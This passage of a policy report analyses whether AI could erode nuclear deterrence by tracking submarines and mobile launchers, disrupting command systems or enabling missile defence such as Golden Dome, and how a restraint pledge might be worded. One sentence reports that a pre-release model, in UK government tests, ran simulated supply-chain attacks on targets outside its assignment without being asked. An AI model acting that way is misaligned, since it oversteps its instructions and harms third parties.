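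This is less reassuring than the evidence on submarines. The main obstacles on land are cost, data processing and deception, and AI could plausibly reduce the first two. Radar satellites also do not have to be installed in an opponent's defended waters. Pimpale's argument about cheap automated engineering is therefore stronger for them than for ocean sensors.

### A new era of counterforce?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the American political scientists Lieber and Press, makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means finding and attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and command systems rather than its cities. They argued that two trends reinforce each other. Missiles have become accurate enough to destroy hardened targets reliably, sometimes with low-yield warheads that would cause little fallout. Sensors have become more varied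 and persistent, and send their data in real time, which makes forces harder to hide. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal, which is almost the opposite of pledging restraint.

Greater accuracy does not help against a launcher whose position is unknown, so for mobile missiles the argument depends on sensors. Lieber and Press made a shorter version of the argument in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, which drew several replies from physicists in 2018. Alvin Saperstein replied that submarines would survive to retaliate whatever happened on land. MacDonald and his MIT colleague Rachel Carr objected that Lieber and Press had listed only trends that favour the searcher. They wrote that tactics and technologies for hiding would improve too, and that predicting which side would win requires comparing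 the two. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) also treats mobile missiles and the systems used to hunt them as evolving in response to each other.

Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but argued that rich countries could keep up with them more easily than poor or technologically limited ones. Launcher crews once had little to fear deep inside their own territory. They now have to time their movements around growing constellations of radar satellites and guard against hidden ground sensors and other means of detection.

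A state that gave up frontier AI could still park its launchers under cover, use landlines instead of radios and build decoys, but it could not easily test the decoys against the best recognition software. Lieber and Press expect the United States to develop better sensors for conventional war in any case. Satellites that can help find launchers also have civilian and treaty-monitoring uses, so a pledge could hardly ban them outright.

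### Large countries and small ones

Launchers are much harder to track in a large country than in a small one. Under cautious assumptions, one of the smaller radars studied by the Congressional Budget Office could watch about 7,000 square km, checking each spot every 10 seconds. Watching all of North Korea this closely would take about 17 satellites in view at once, and watching a tenth of Russia would take more than 240. The full constellations would have to be larger, because satellites spend much of each orbit over other parts of the world. An attacker that already knew where the launchers were could watch much smaller areas, but would have to search again whenever it lost one.

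Lieber and Press illustrated their case by analyzing how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. They acknowledged in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China, as Ludvik (2017) pointed out in his review of their article, *Article Review 88*. He thought readers could easily overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. North Korea also has less room to retreat from its borders than those countries, so nearby aircraft and missiles could reach its launchers sooner after a sighting.

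North Korea can compensate by having many launchers. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and reports preparations to build substantially more. An attacker that could not tell which were nuclear would have to destroy them all. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, ten would survive on average. If North Korea's estimated 60 warheads were spread at random among the 200 launchers, about three warheads would survive, on missiles that could still threaten South Korea or Japan.

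Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but that none of the crises between them ended in one. He credits mainly conventional deterrence, along with alliances, norms and geography. These restraints would matter more as the technical obstacles to such attacks weakened. A promise of restraint might therefore be worth more to North Korea than to Russia, but it would also be harder to obtain. Lieber and Press used the example of a North Korea that had begun to threaten or use its nuclear weapons to explain why counterforce could be extraordinarily valuable in a war.

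## Disabling command systems, intercepting survivors, and whether the threats add up

An attacker that missed a few submarines or mobile launchers might still escape retaliation if their crews never received an order to fire, or if its missile defences stopped whatever they launched. Either would allow a less thorough search, because an attacker that can cope with ten surviving missiles does not need to find those ten beforehand.

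### What an attacker would have to interrupt

Before a state retaliates, sensors normally report an attack, officers judge whether the report is true, leaders decide what to do, and a communications network carries their order to the crews. An attacker could try to interrupt any of these steps, but nuclear-armed states have several ways of carrying out each one. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. They include satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, several kinds of radar, sensors for nuclear explosions, and fixed and mobile command centres.

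Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing where they are would not help an attacker much. Winter-Levy thought AI might make it easier to find mobile command posts on land, target airborne ones, or attack early-warning satellites. He considered cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference and the hardest to assess.

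Redundancy makes it difficult to cut off a force's orders completely. If a force has five independent ways to receive an order, and an attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each, the attacker has only a 59% chance of cutting all five. As with launchers, this calculation depends on independence, and channels that share software could fail together. States therefore use networks that run on different frequencies and different software, and some of their equipment may not be digital.

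The attacker would also have to keep every channel closed until it had destroyed the remaining weapons, because a submarine that had been cut off could still receive an order later. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack might mainly give the attacker more time to search for those weapons.

A short delay would matter most for silos, because their missiles may have to launch before the attacker's warheads land. Pimpale, the blogger who argued that cheap engineering could make counterforce practical, estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. A few minutes of confusion would widen that gap, but would hardly affect a submarine at sea, whose commander has no need to fire within the hour.

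Some states have also arranged for retaliation without a fresh order. A British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may instruct the commander to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it detected that the national leadership had been destroyed. Cutting off the leadership of a state with such arrangements could cause the retaliation that the attacker hoped to prevent. These arrangements also raise the risk of accidental or unauthorized use, which grows as governments delegate launch authority to lower levels.

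Finally, the attacker cannot safely rehearse on the real network. Testing malicious software there could look like the start of a first strike, and keeping hidden access for years risks discovery. The attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system, and a routine software update could make the model wrong without the attacker noticing.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no current model captures the complexity of the whole command enterprise during a real crisis. The article is about the danger of states putting AI into their own command systems, but an outsider trying to model those systems would have less information and would presumably do worse than their owners.

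### What the cyber evaluations measure

AI systems have become much better at cyberattack in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework. Seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High" for the first time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also examined Astra, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers the target trusts. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment, so the figure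 partly reflects how readily the model strays from its instructions.

These results are a poor guide to attacks on nuclear command. Testers can run a simulation many times and count the successes, while an attacker on a nuclear-armed state may get one attempt. If attempts were independent and each had a 29.2% chance of success, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once about 82% of the time, but one who needed five separate attacks to succeed at the same moment would manage it about once in 470 attempts. Neither figure describes a real network, but the difference shows why a model that is dangerous to ordinary companies might still be unable to disable nuclear command.

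In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) cites the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws, but thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack warning systems outright. He expects the attacker to use such flaws to confuse the defenders, delay them or make them doubt what they see.

AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, and Winter-Levy counts defenders' own AI among the obstacles an attacker would face. A state that forgoes frontier AI would have less of that protection. It could still isolate its networks and keep older equipment in service, but a rival with frontier AI might find software flaws that the state's own tools had missed. The case for a restraint pledge covering command systems is therefore stronger than their record of redundancy alone would suggest.

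### Why a weak defence can stop a weakened attack

A missile defence has three chances to stop a long-range missile, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The first is the boost phase, when the rocket is still burning and its bright exhaust is easy to see, but this lasts less than three minutes on modern solid-fuel missiles. The warheads then coast through space for 30 to 45 minutes, and decoys can travel with them because, without air resistance, a light object follows the same path as a heavy one. The last chance comes after the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, when the defender has about 30 seconds and can protect only small areas.

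No existing system could stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting its target. The table applies that figure to attacks of different sizes. It also shows a force of 180, the number of long-range ground-based interceptors in a national defence that the Congressional Budget Office modelled in May 2026. The calculation assumes that the defender spreads its interceptors evenly across the warheads, that each shot succeeds or fails independently, and that there are no decoys.

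| Warheads reaching the defence | Average number that get past 44 interceptors | Average number that get past 180 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | Almost none |
| 40 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 376 | 301 |

The larger defence would let 301 of 400 warheads through, which makes it almost useless against a full attack. If a first strike had already destroyed 90% of the warheads, the defence would let through only about one of the remaining 40. Strategists call such a depleted response a "ragged retaliation".

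In the earlier example of 20 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each one had only a 12% chance of destroying them all. If the attacker also had a defence with 44 interceptors, and each surviving launcher fired three warheads, the attacker's chance of avoiding any nuclear explosion on its territory would rise to about 88%. Improving missile defence can therefore help an attacker as much as getting better at finding launchers.

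Decoys largely undo this result. If nine convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the defender would have to spread its interceptors over ten times as many objects, and the attacker's chance of escaping would fall from 88% to about 20%. The 55% figure is also generous. War on the Rocks says that the few tests of these interceptors were scripted for success and did not include realistic attacks with multiple warheads and sophisticated decoys.

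AI might help to distinguish warheads from decoys by combining data from several sensors. But as with software for recognizing launchers, the designers could not count on seeing an opponent's decoys before a war. Winter-Levy added that a state expecting others to watch its missile tests could deliberately make the tests misleading. A state could also use weapons that avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that supposedly can travel thousands of miles, and interceptors in space would be no use against it.

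### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, later named Golden Dome, to protect the United States against missiles from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. The first stage is far more modest, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would deal with attacks by "rogue" states and with decapitation strikes (surprise attacks on a country's leaders). According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon plans to finish this stage by 2028, mainly by connecting systems it already has. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

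The most controversial part of the programme is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which could attack missiles during the boost phase, before they release any decoys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the Congressional Budget Office's design, which uses 7,800 satellites to stop up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. It needs 780 satellites for each missile because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a few would be close enough to reach a given missile in under three minutes. At $22 million each, one full set would cost about $172 billion, and the United States would have to replace it every five years.

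The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a defence consistent with Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says his programme will cost $185 billion over ten years and that outside estimates are based on a misunderstanding of the design, which is largely secret. Much of the difference could come from the satellites. He told Congress in April that the final design might not include them, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

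In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first ground tests for the orbiting interceptors. Bloomberg reported on 30 November that the Pentagon had since cut five of them from parts of the competition because they performed poorly at that stage. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but can still compete to build the hardware. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Funding is uncertain because the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve another $18 billion Trump had requested.

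A full-scale Russian attack today would overwhelm even the budget office's larger design. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, more than the orbiting layer could handle at once. But an attack from ten surviving mobile launchers would be within the system's capacity. The budget office says the system could "fully engage" an attack of that size, but Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* quotes the office's caution that fully engaging an attack is not the same as fully defeating it.

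Interceptors meant to protect American leaders in Washington from a Russian first strike could also stop part of Russia's retaliation after an American one. The budget office concluded that the system's strategic effects would depend on what adversaries believed it could do and how they responded. The Congressional Research Service has raised similar questions about Russia and China, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Russian planners deciding today what to build for the 2040s cannot assume that Golden Dome will fail just because it is struggling in 2026.

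### How quickly research becomes hardware

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that these dangers could combine. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its rivals in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer has to fear those weapons. A strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

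Their list of possible causes includes transparent oceans, the ability to locate every mobile launcher, and missile defences that can stop any retaliation. They do not estimate how likely each is. Their case rests mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all intellectual work. They expect it to speed up every kind of military innovation at once and to produce weapons nobody has yet imagined.

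Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes a more specific argument that does not depend on superintelligence. He lists six things an attacker would have to do, from finding submarines to overcoming the moral taboo on nuclear use. Like his blog post, the essay relies on AI making military hardware cheaper. He expects automated engineering and paperwork to cut hardware costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

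Cheaper interceptors would matter because of the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. The state without advanced AI could then go bankrupt trying to add missiles faster than its opponent could add interceptors.

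Pimpale suggests a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space. At the Congressional Budget Office's figures of $22 million per satellite and a five-year life, the constellation would cost around $440 billion a year if each satellite carried one interceptor. A tenfold cost reduction would bring this to $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford. If stopping each missile took 780 satellites, as in the budget office's design, the constellation could stop about 128 missiles launched together. That is fewer than Russia's whole force, but probably more than would survive a successful first strike.

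The tenfold reduction is harder to justify. Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, and another 21% or 22% on administration. If AI eliminated both costs, the companies would still have to pay for production and launches, which account for 31% to 51% of spending. Their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

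Pimpale answers that components are expensive for the same reasons as the finished product. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing. Savings could therefore spread through the supply chain, but AI cannot do the physical tests, and someone still has to build the factories.

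Time is subject to a similar limit, because speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. This is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If design and analysis take eight years of a ten-year weapons programme, even infinitely fast AI leaves two years of building and testing, or five years if design and analysis take only five. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck, and he estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rivals.

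Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect the process to take longer. Even after a sudden technical breakthrough, they argue, armed forces would have to test the new systems, revise their plans and reorganize around them, and their rivals would respond in the meantime. They think the danger depends on whether the attacker's technology advances faster than its rivals adapt. If it does, even a gradual improvement could leave those rivals dangerously vulnerable for a time.

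Rivals would notice new hardware more easily than new software. They would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit or a vast network of underwater sensors, and would have years to respond to either. But an adversary could secretly install better software for analysing the images and sonar recordings it already collects. Winter-Levy considers this a serious complication because other states might not know about the breakthrough. On the available evidence, a complete disarming capability would need too much new hardware to appear suddenly. It is easier to imagine a state suddenly losing confidence in one part of its deterrent, such as mobile launchers.

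### How much certainty an attacker needs

The disagreement is also about what leaders would do with an imperfect capability. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, although nobody could test it under real conditions, and risk his country's cities on that belief. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not use that advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

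Many academics think anything short of near-certainty is worthless in such a case, because destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would still leave enough to devastate the United States. American governments have long aimed instead for damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an opponent's nuclear forces could do, partly by destroying them before they are used. On this view, losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. Winter-Levy also noted an argument that being able to limit damage makes American threats to escalate more believable.

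Pimpale also suggests that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he thinks some governments would accept. Fewer deaths would weaken the moral objection, but the attacker would be no more certain that it had found every submarine. A leader worried about retaliation would gain much more from better missile defence, so Pimpale's argument depends heavily on the interceptors.

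A state might also benefit from such a capability without using it. Pimpale describes a leading power that openly builds the necessary systems so that its rival gives in without a fight. This avoids the risk of a war but gives the rival time to devise countermeasures. Winter-Levy doubts that even a great advantage would so easily make other states obey. He pointed out that the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite clear technological superiority.

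Fear of AI-enabled disarmament is justified if cheap hardware arrives within a few years and leaders would accept the loss of a city or two, but not if deployment is slow and leaders would demand near-certainty. The evidence favours the second view for the next decade, particularly for states with submarines in the open ocean. It gives much less guidance about the 2040s, when a forgoing state would still depend on decisions it had made years earlier.

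### Why an unlikely threat may still call for assurance

A government may want protection against a disarming strike even if it thinks one is unlikely. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that a rival will acquire the necessary capability within 20 years. It would then face the same chance of losing its main protection against coercion, perhaps permanently. Few governments would sign an agreement on those terms if a credible assurance could reduce the risk.

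Fear of a first strike can do harm beyond creating pressure to launch early. Pimpale expects states that doubt their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals and contest one another's use of space. Winter-Levy is far less worried about the deterrents but also expects arsenals to grow. He warns that launchers driven faster to avoid attack will have more accidents.

States might also give more control to machines. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the more confidence nuclear-armed states have in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. An assurance that increased their confidence could therefore reduce this risk even if the threat it addressed was never realistic. It could also increase the risk if it led a state to neglect real weaknesses in its forces.

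The leading power's incentive to agree is less obvious. Pimpale thinks it would have no reason to join a treaty from which only the weaker side gained. That objection has less force if the weaker side offers to give up frontier AI in return. The leading power would then face a slower race, fewer competitors, and rivals less likely to launch nuclear weapons by mistake.

Timing gives both sides a further reason to act early. Pimpale argues that sabotaging a rival's AI projects would work only before the rival's lead became too large. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of a strategic monopoly could lead states to attack data centres while they still can. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Even a state that thinks it will probably remain secure may be tempted to strike early if it expects that it could not correct a mistake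 later.

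## Separating nuclear counterforce from ordinary surveillance

A promise not to use AI against another state's nuclear deterrent is hard to apply because the sensors that could threaten the deterrent also have other uses. Navies use the same sonar against every kind of submarine, and a radar satellite that could help find a mobile launcher can also map a flood. Too narrow a promise would leave the deterrent exposed, while too broad a promise would require the leading AI power to give up part of its ordinary defence and some civilian science.

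### Five ways to write the promise

Drafters could define the forbidden activity by its purpose, its targets, the capability it creates, the conduct it involves or the equipment a state deploys. The wordings below are illustrative, and their numbers are placeholders.

| Rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No party will build or train an AI system in order to find, track or disable another party's nuclear forces. |
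| Target | No party will use AI to find, track or disable the forces and command facilities listed in the annex. |
| Capability | No party will possess a system that can track a submerged submarine to within 5 km for more than six hours, or a road vehicle to within 1 km for more than ten minutes. |
| Conduct | No party will trail another party's ballistic missile submarines or enter its nuclear command networks. |
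| Deployment | Parties may research ways to find or disable nuclear forces but will not field them. The annex limits the number and location of sensors and interceptors. |

The purpose rule comes closest to what a forgoing state fears and interferes least with other work. It would bar a laboratory from training software on pictures of Russia's Yars launchers to help missiles hit those launchers. But a navy could build equally good software to hunt attack submarines and then use it unchanged against missile submarines, and only people inside the programme would know why they had built it.

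Even inspectors with wide access struggle to establish what equipment is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes how the Allies tried to limit German arms production after the First World War. Their inspectors had to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery intended for weapons, but many of Germany's 7,000 factories could produce both military and civilian goods. Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. A leading AI power could also refuse inspectors, which Germany could not do after losing the war.

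Using AI to search for a listed submarine would break a target rule whatever the reason for the search. A state could list its missile submarines by name without saying where they are, and its launchers by type, but listing a secret command post would reveal its location to an attacker. To comply, software that scans images for military vehicles must leave out nuclear launchers, which it can do only if it recognizes them, so the software still contains a launcher detector. Its owner could start keeping the detections at any time, and the state that owns the launchers would see no change.

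The capability rule would cover a system built for conventional war even before anyone used it against nuclear forces. Limits on capability have worked when outsiders could observe what was being limited. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships, and governments checked compliance through their own intelligence services. A system's tracking performance is harder to determine because it depends on the surroundings. In the deep South China Sea, noise differs by 20 decibels between winter and summer. Under spherical spreading, that difference could change a sonar array's range tenfold, so the same array might comply with the rule in one season but not the other.

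Several systems that each complied with the limit could also break it together. Three radar networks that could each follow a truck for ten minutes might follow it for half an hour by handing off the tracking from one to the next. A system's owner might not know how well it would perform against a rival's newest submarine, and proving that it performed badly would show the rival where to hide.

The conduct rule applies to acts, whether or not a state uses AI to carry them out. The victim can sometimes detect a violation, as when a submarine's crew hears a pursuer or technicians find malicious code. But skilled trailing and hacking often go unnoticed, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance. The rule also does not cover anything a state can do from a distance, such as listening across an ocean or analysing satellite images, so a government could comply with it while preparing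 almost every part of an attack.

The case for a deployment rule is that a complete disarming capability would probably need a great deal of new hardware. Other states can count satellites and large interceptor sites, although they would find seabed sensors much harder to count. The rule's weakness is that better signal processing could let the same radar satellites spot a slow vehicle much faster, which a limit on the number of satellites would not prevent. To allow for better software, drafters would have to set lower limits, which states would be less willing to accept.

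### Applying the rules to hard cases

The table applies each rule as worded above and assumes that the state whose forces are at stake is a party to the pledge.

| Case | Purpose | Target | Capability | Conduct | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting attack submarines to protect shipping | Allowed | Allowed until AI tracks a listed submarine | Banned if tracking is good enough | Allowed | Depends on location |
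| Seabed sensors guarding cables | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if short-ranged | Allowed | Depends on location |
| Listening for whales or earthquakes | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Depends on location |
| Civilian radar satellites | Allowed | Allowed | Large networks may break it | Allowed | Count towards the limit |
| Asking a general AI model to find launchers in images | Model allowed, request disputed | Request banned | Allowed without live tracking | Allowed | Allowed |
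| Tracking North Korean launchers for an ally | Banned | Banned | Banned if tracking is good enough | Allowed | Depends on satellite numbers |
| Conventional strike on nuclear-capable bombers | Disputed | Banned if AI finds listed bombers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Submarine or command network with both roles | Disputed | Depends on the list | Covers the submarine only | Disputed | Covers sensors, not hacking |

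Navies have to find attack submarines to protect merchant ships. A sonar operator who faintly hears a nuclear-powered submarine may not know at first whether it carries long-range missiles. Finding out requires listening for longer, which is also how trailing starts. A workable conduct rule would therefore have to allow brief contacts and require the navy to break off once it had identified a missile submarine. One accidental contact would do limited harm because the submarine's position would soon be out of date, but repeated contacts could reveal its patrol habits.

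Location is a better guide to what anti-submarine forces are doing. A frigate escorting tankers across the Atlantic looks different from a sonar network off a Russian missile submarine base. The parties could agree to keep anti-submarine forces out of certain waters, but a rival's attack submarines could then shelter there too. The leading power would have to decide whether the agreement was worth giving those submarines a refuge.

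Whether the sensors that guard an undersea cable are threatening can depend on where the cable runs. For example, sensors guarding a cable through the Miyako Strait could also detect Chinese submarines leaving for the Pacific. Limiting the sensors' range would help, since they don't need to pick up a quiet submarine many kilometres away to detect an anchor dragging near the cable.

Underwater microphones that record whales or earthquakes may also record submarines. Old recordings are of little use for aiming weapons, so scientists could delay publishing data from sensitive areas. A day's delay would do little harm to most whale research, but earthquake and tsunami warnings depend on live data, and delaying it could lead to deaths.

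Civilian radar satellites can expose military equipment without anyone intending it. Hollings, in *Israeli researcher discovers American patriot missiles can be pinpointed*, reports that Harel Dan found cross-shaped interference in free images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European mapping satellites. Some of the crosses matched known sites of American Patriot air defence batteries, whose radars transmit in the same frequency band. Hollings writes that the method can locate the batteries in near real time, but the two satellites took six days to map the globe. The method also detects only radars that are transmitting, so it would miss a silent missile launcher. The discovery still matters to drafters, because a use that a satellite's builders never considered could break a target rule.

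The same problem is more severe with a general AI model. An analyst could give it a satellite image and ask it to mark the missile launchers, and the only evidence might be a line in a computer log. In an Arms Control Association article on AI and nuclear command, General Jack Shanahan names two tools already close to such work: the image-recognition software of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, and language models that help to analyse missions. A developer could train its public model to refuse requests about nuclear launchers, but its own government could use a version without the refusals. The purpose rule would also permit some of these requests, such as counting launchers to verify a treaty.

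North Korea's launchers are politically the hardest of these cases. Many could fire conventional as well as nuclear missiles at South Korea, which has good reason to look for them. A US pledge to North Korea that covered these launchers would be a promise not to help an ally find missiles that might soon hit Seoul. An exception for imminent attack would probably apply in the very crises for which North Korea wanted the pledge. The United States could keep sending launch warnings, which help people take shelter, while withholding the live positions of launchers. The pledge would also have to cover help to other countries, or a leading power could do through an ally what it had promised not to do itself.

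### Forces with both nuclear and conventional roles

Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 shows how broadly a target rule could apply. The Russian bombers it destroyed could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had also used such aircraft to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. If the rule covered all nuclear-capable bombers, a leading AI power that supplied software for finding them would have broken its promise by helping a country defend itself.

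Leaving bombers out would cost Russia little of its second-strike capability. France would lose more, because aircraft are the only backup to its submarines.

Short-range missiles are even harder to protect. Vaynman and Volpe note that 12 brigades of Russia's ground forces have the Iskander-M, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead up to 500 km. An army fighting those brigades could not promise to leave the missiles alone.

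China's DF-26 is a more serious problem for the pledge because it may make up a large part of China's mobile nuclear force. Suppose 100 of its 300 launchers have a nuclear role and the rest are conventional. An opponent that was free to attack the conventional launchers but could not tell the two kinds apart might destroy 200 launchers at random. That would destroy about 67 of the nuclear launchers, even though the opponent did not intend to attack China's deterrent.

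Protecting all 300 would solve that problem, but China could then fire conventional missiles from launchers that its opponent had promised not to track. Other states could gain the same protection by giving a nuclear role to a few missiles in each conventional unit, which would make accidental nuclear escalation more likely.

Drafters could avoid the question of warheads if they defined the protected forces by range. The 1987 US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warheads they carried. A restraint pledge could likewise cover all intercontinental missiles and ballistic missile submarines, and nothing else. This would suit the United States and Russia, which keep their long-range nuclear missiles apart from their general-purpose forces. But it would exclude China's DF-26 missiles and Israel's submarines, which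 may carry nuclear cruise missiles. China could gain protection for some DF-26s by basing its nuclear launchers separately and making them look different, but this would also make them easier to identify if the pledge failed.

Nuclear command networks have no characteristic like range that clearly separates them from other networks. Shanahan explains for the Arms Control Association that US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Monitoring includes gathering information about events around the world, so a ban on entering any network that contributed to it would outlaw a large share of ordinary spying. Many conventional sensors and networks also feed into nuclear command systems, or could. Shanahan adds that the boundary between nuclear and conventional systems is even less clear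 in some other nuclear-armed states.

A narrower conduct rule could protect only the networks that carry launch orders and the sensors that warn of nuclear attack. Even this rule would require the owner to reveal something about which systems those were. A hacker might also enter one by mistake while spying on conventional forces. Even if the hacker left at once, the owner might later find traces of the intrusion and be unable to tell whether it was an error or preparation for a first strike.

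### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe developed a theory of why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. They rated 24 weapon technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is higher when the two uses look different, follow different development paths and appear in different places, and when converting one to the other is slow. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which is partly a matter of cost.

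When distinguishability is low, states need closer inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections reveal more about other weapons and industries when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", because states need inspections that they cannot safely accept. They placed five technologies there, including cyber weapons and modern drones. Of the five, only biological weapons became the subject of an agreement, and it had no provisions for verification.

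A technology can become easier to limit, as rockets did. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in the 1960s, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

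A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the US Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It also warned that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian activities in space.

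Political relations changed over the same years, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decided these outcomes. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about biological weapons, where verification talks also failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Five technologies are also too few to show that agreement in the dead zone is impossible. The theory is more useful for identifying what would make a particular limit difficult.

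The table applies it to the technologies that matter for the pledge. Vaynman and Volpe put AI and modern space technology, which would include radar satellites, in the dead zone. They rate air defence, including missile interceptors, as distinguishable but widely used. The sonar array row is an inference, because their data cover complete weapons and weapon platforms and so they did not rate sonar arrays. The last column adds a distinction that their variables do not measure.

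| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used? | Can they tell nuclear from conventional military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Rarely | Very widely, in both | Rarely |
| Radar satellites | Often not | Widely, in both | Rarely |
| Sonar arrays | Usually if towed by a warship, less often on the seabed | Widely in navies, less in civilian life | Mainly by location |
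| Interceptors | Yes | Widely for air defence, much less against long-range missiles | Partly, by range and number |

The last column matters because hunting an attack submarine and hunting a missile submarine are both military activities. Observers can recognise a warship towing a sonar array, but they can't tell from that which submarines it is following. Interceptors are the easiest to limit, because a defence meant to stop ten missiles looks different from one meant to stop hundreds. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to classify, since a single one could resemble another kind of satellite, but a fleet of many thousands would be difficult to pass off as something else.

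### Whether general-purpose AI defeats every definition

Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face insurmountable challenges. A restraint pledge is difficult because one general model may be able to read satellite images, write sonar software and plan a search, although nobody built it for any of those tasks. Banning every model with such abilities would amount to banning frontier AI, which the agreement would let the leading power keep. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled devices in weapons would face severe political obstacles. A rival that knew how a company trained a model would still not know what military analysts later asked it to do.

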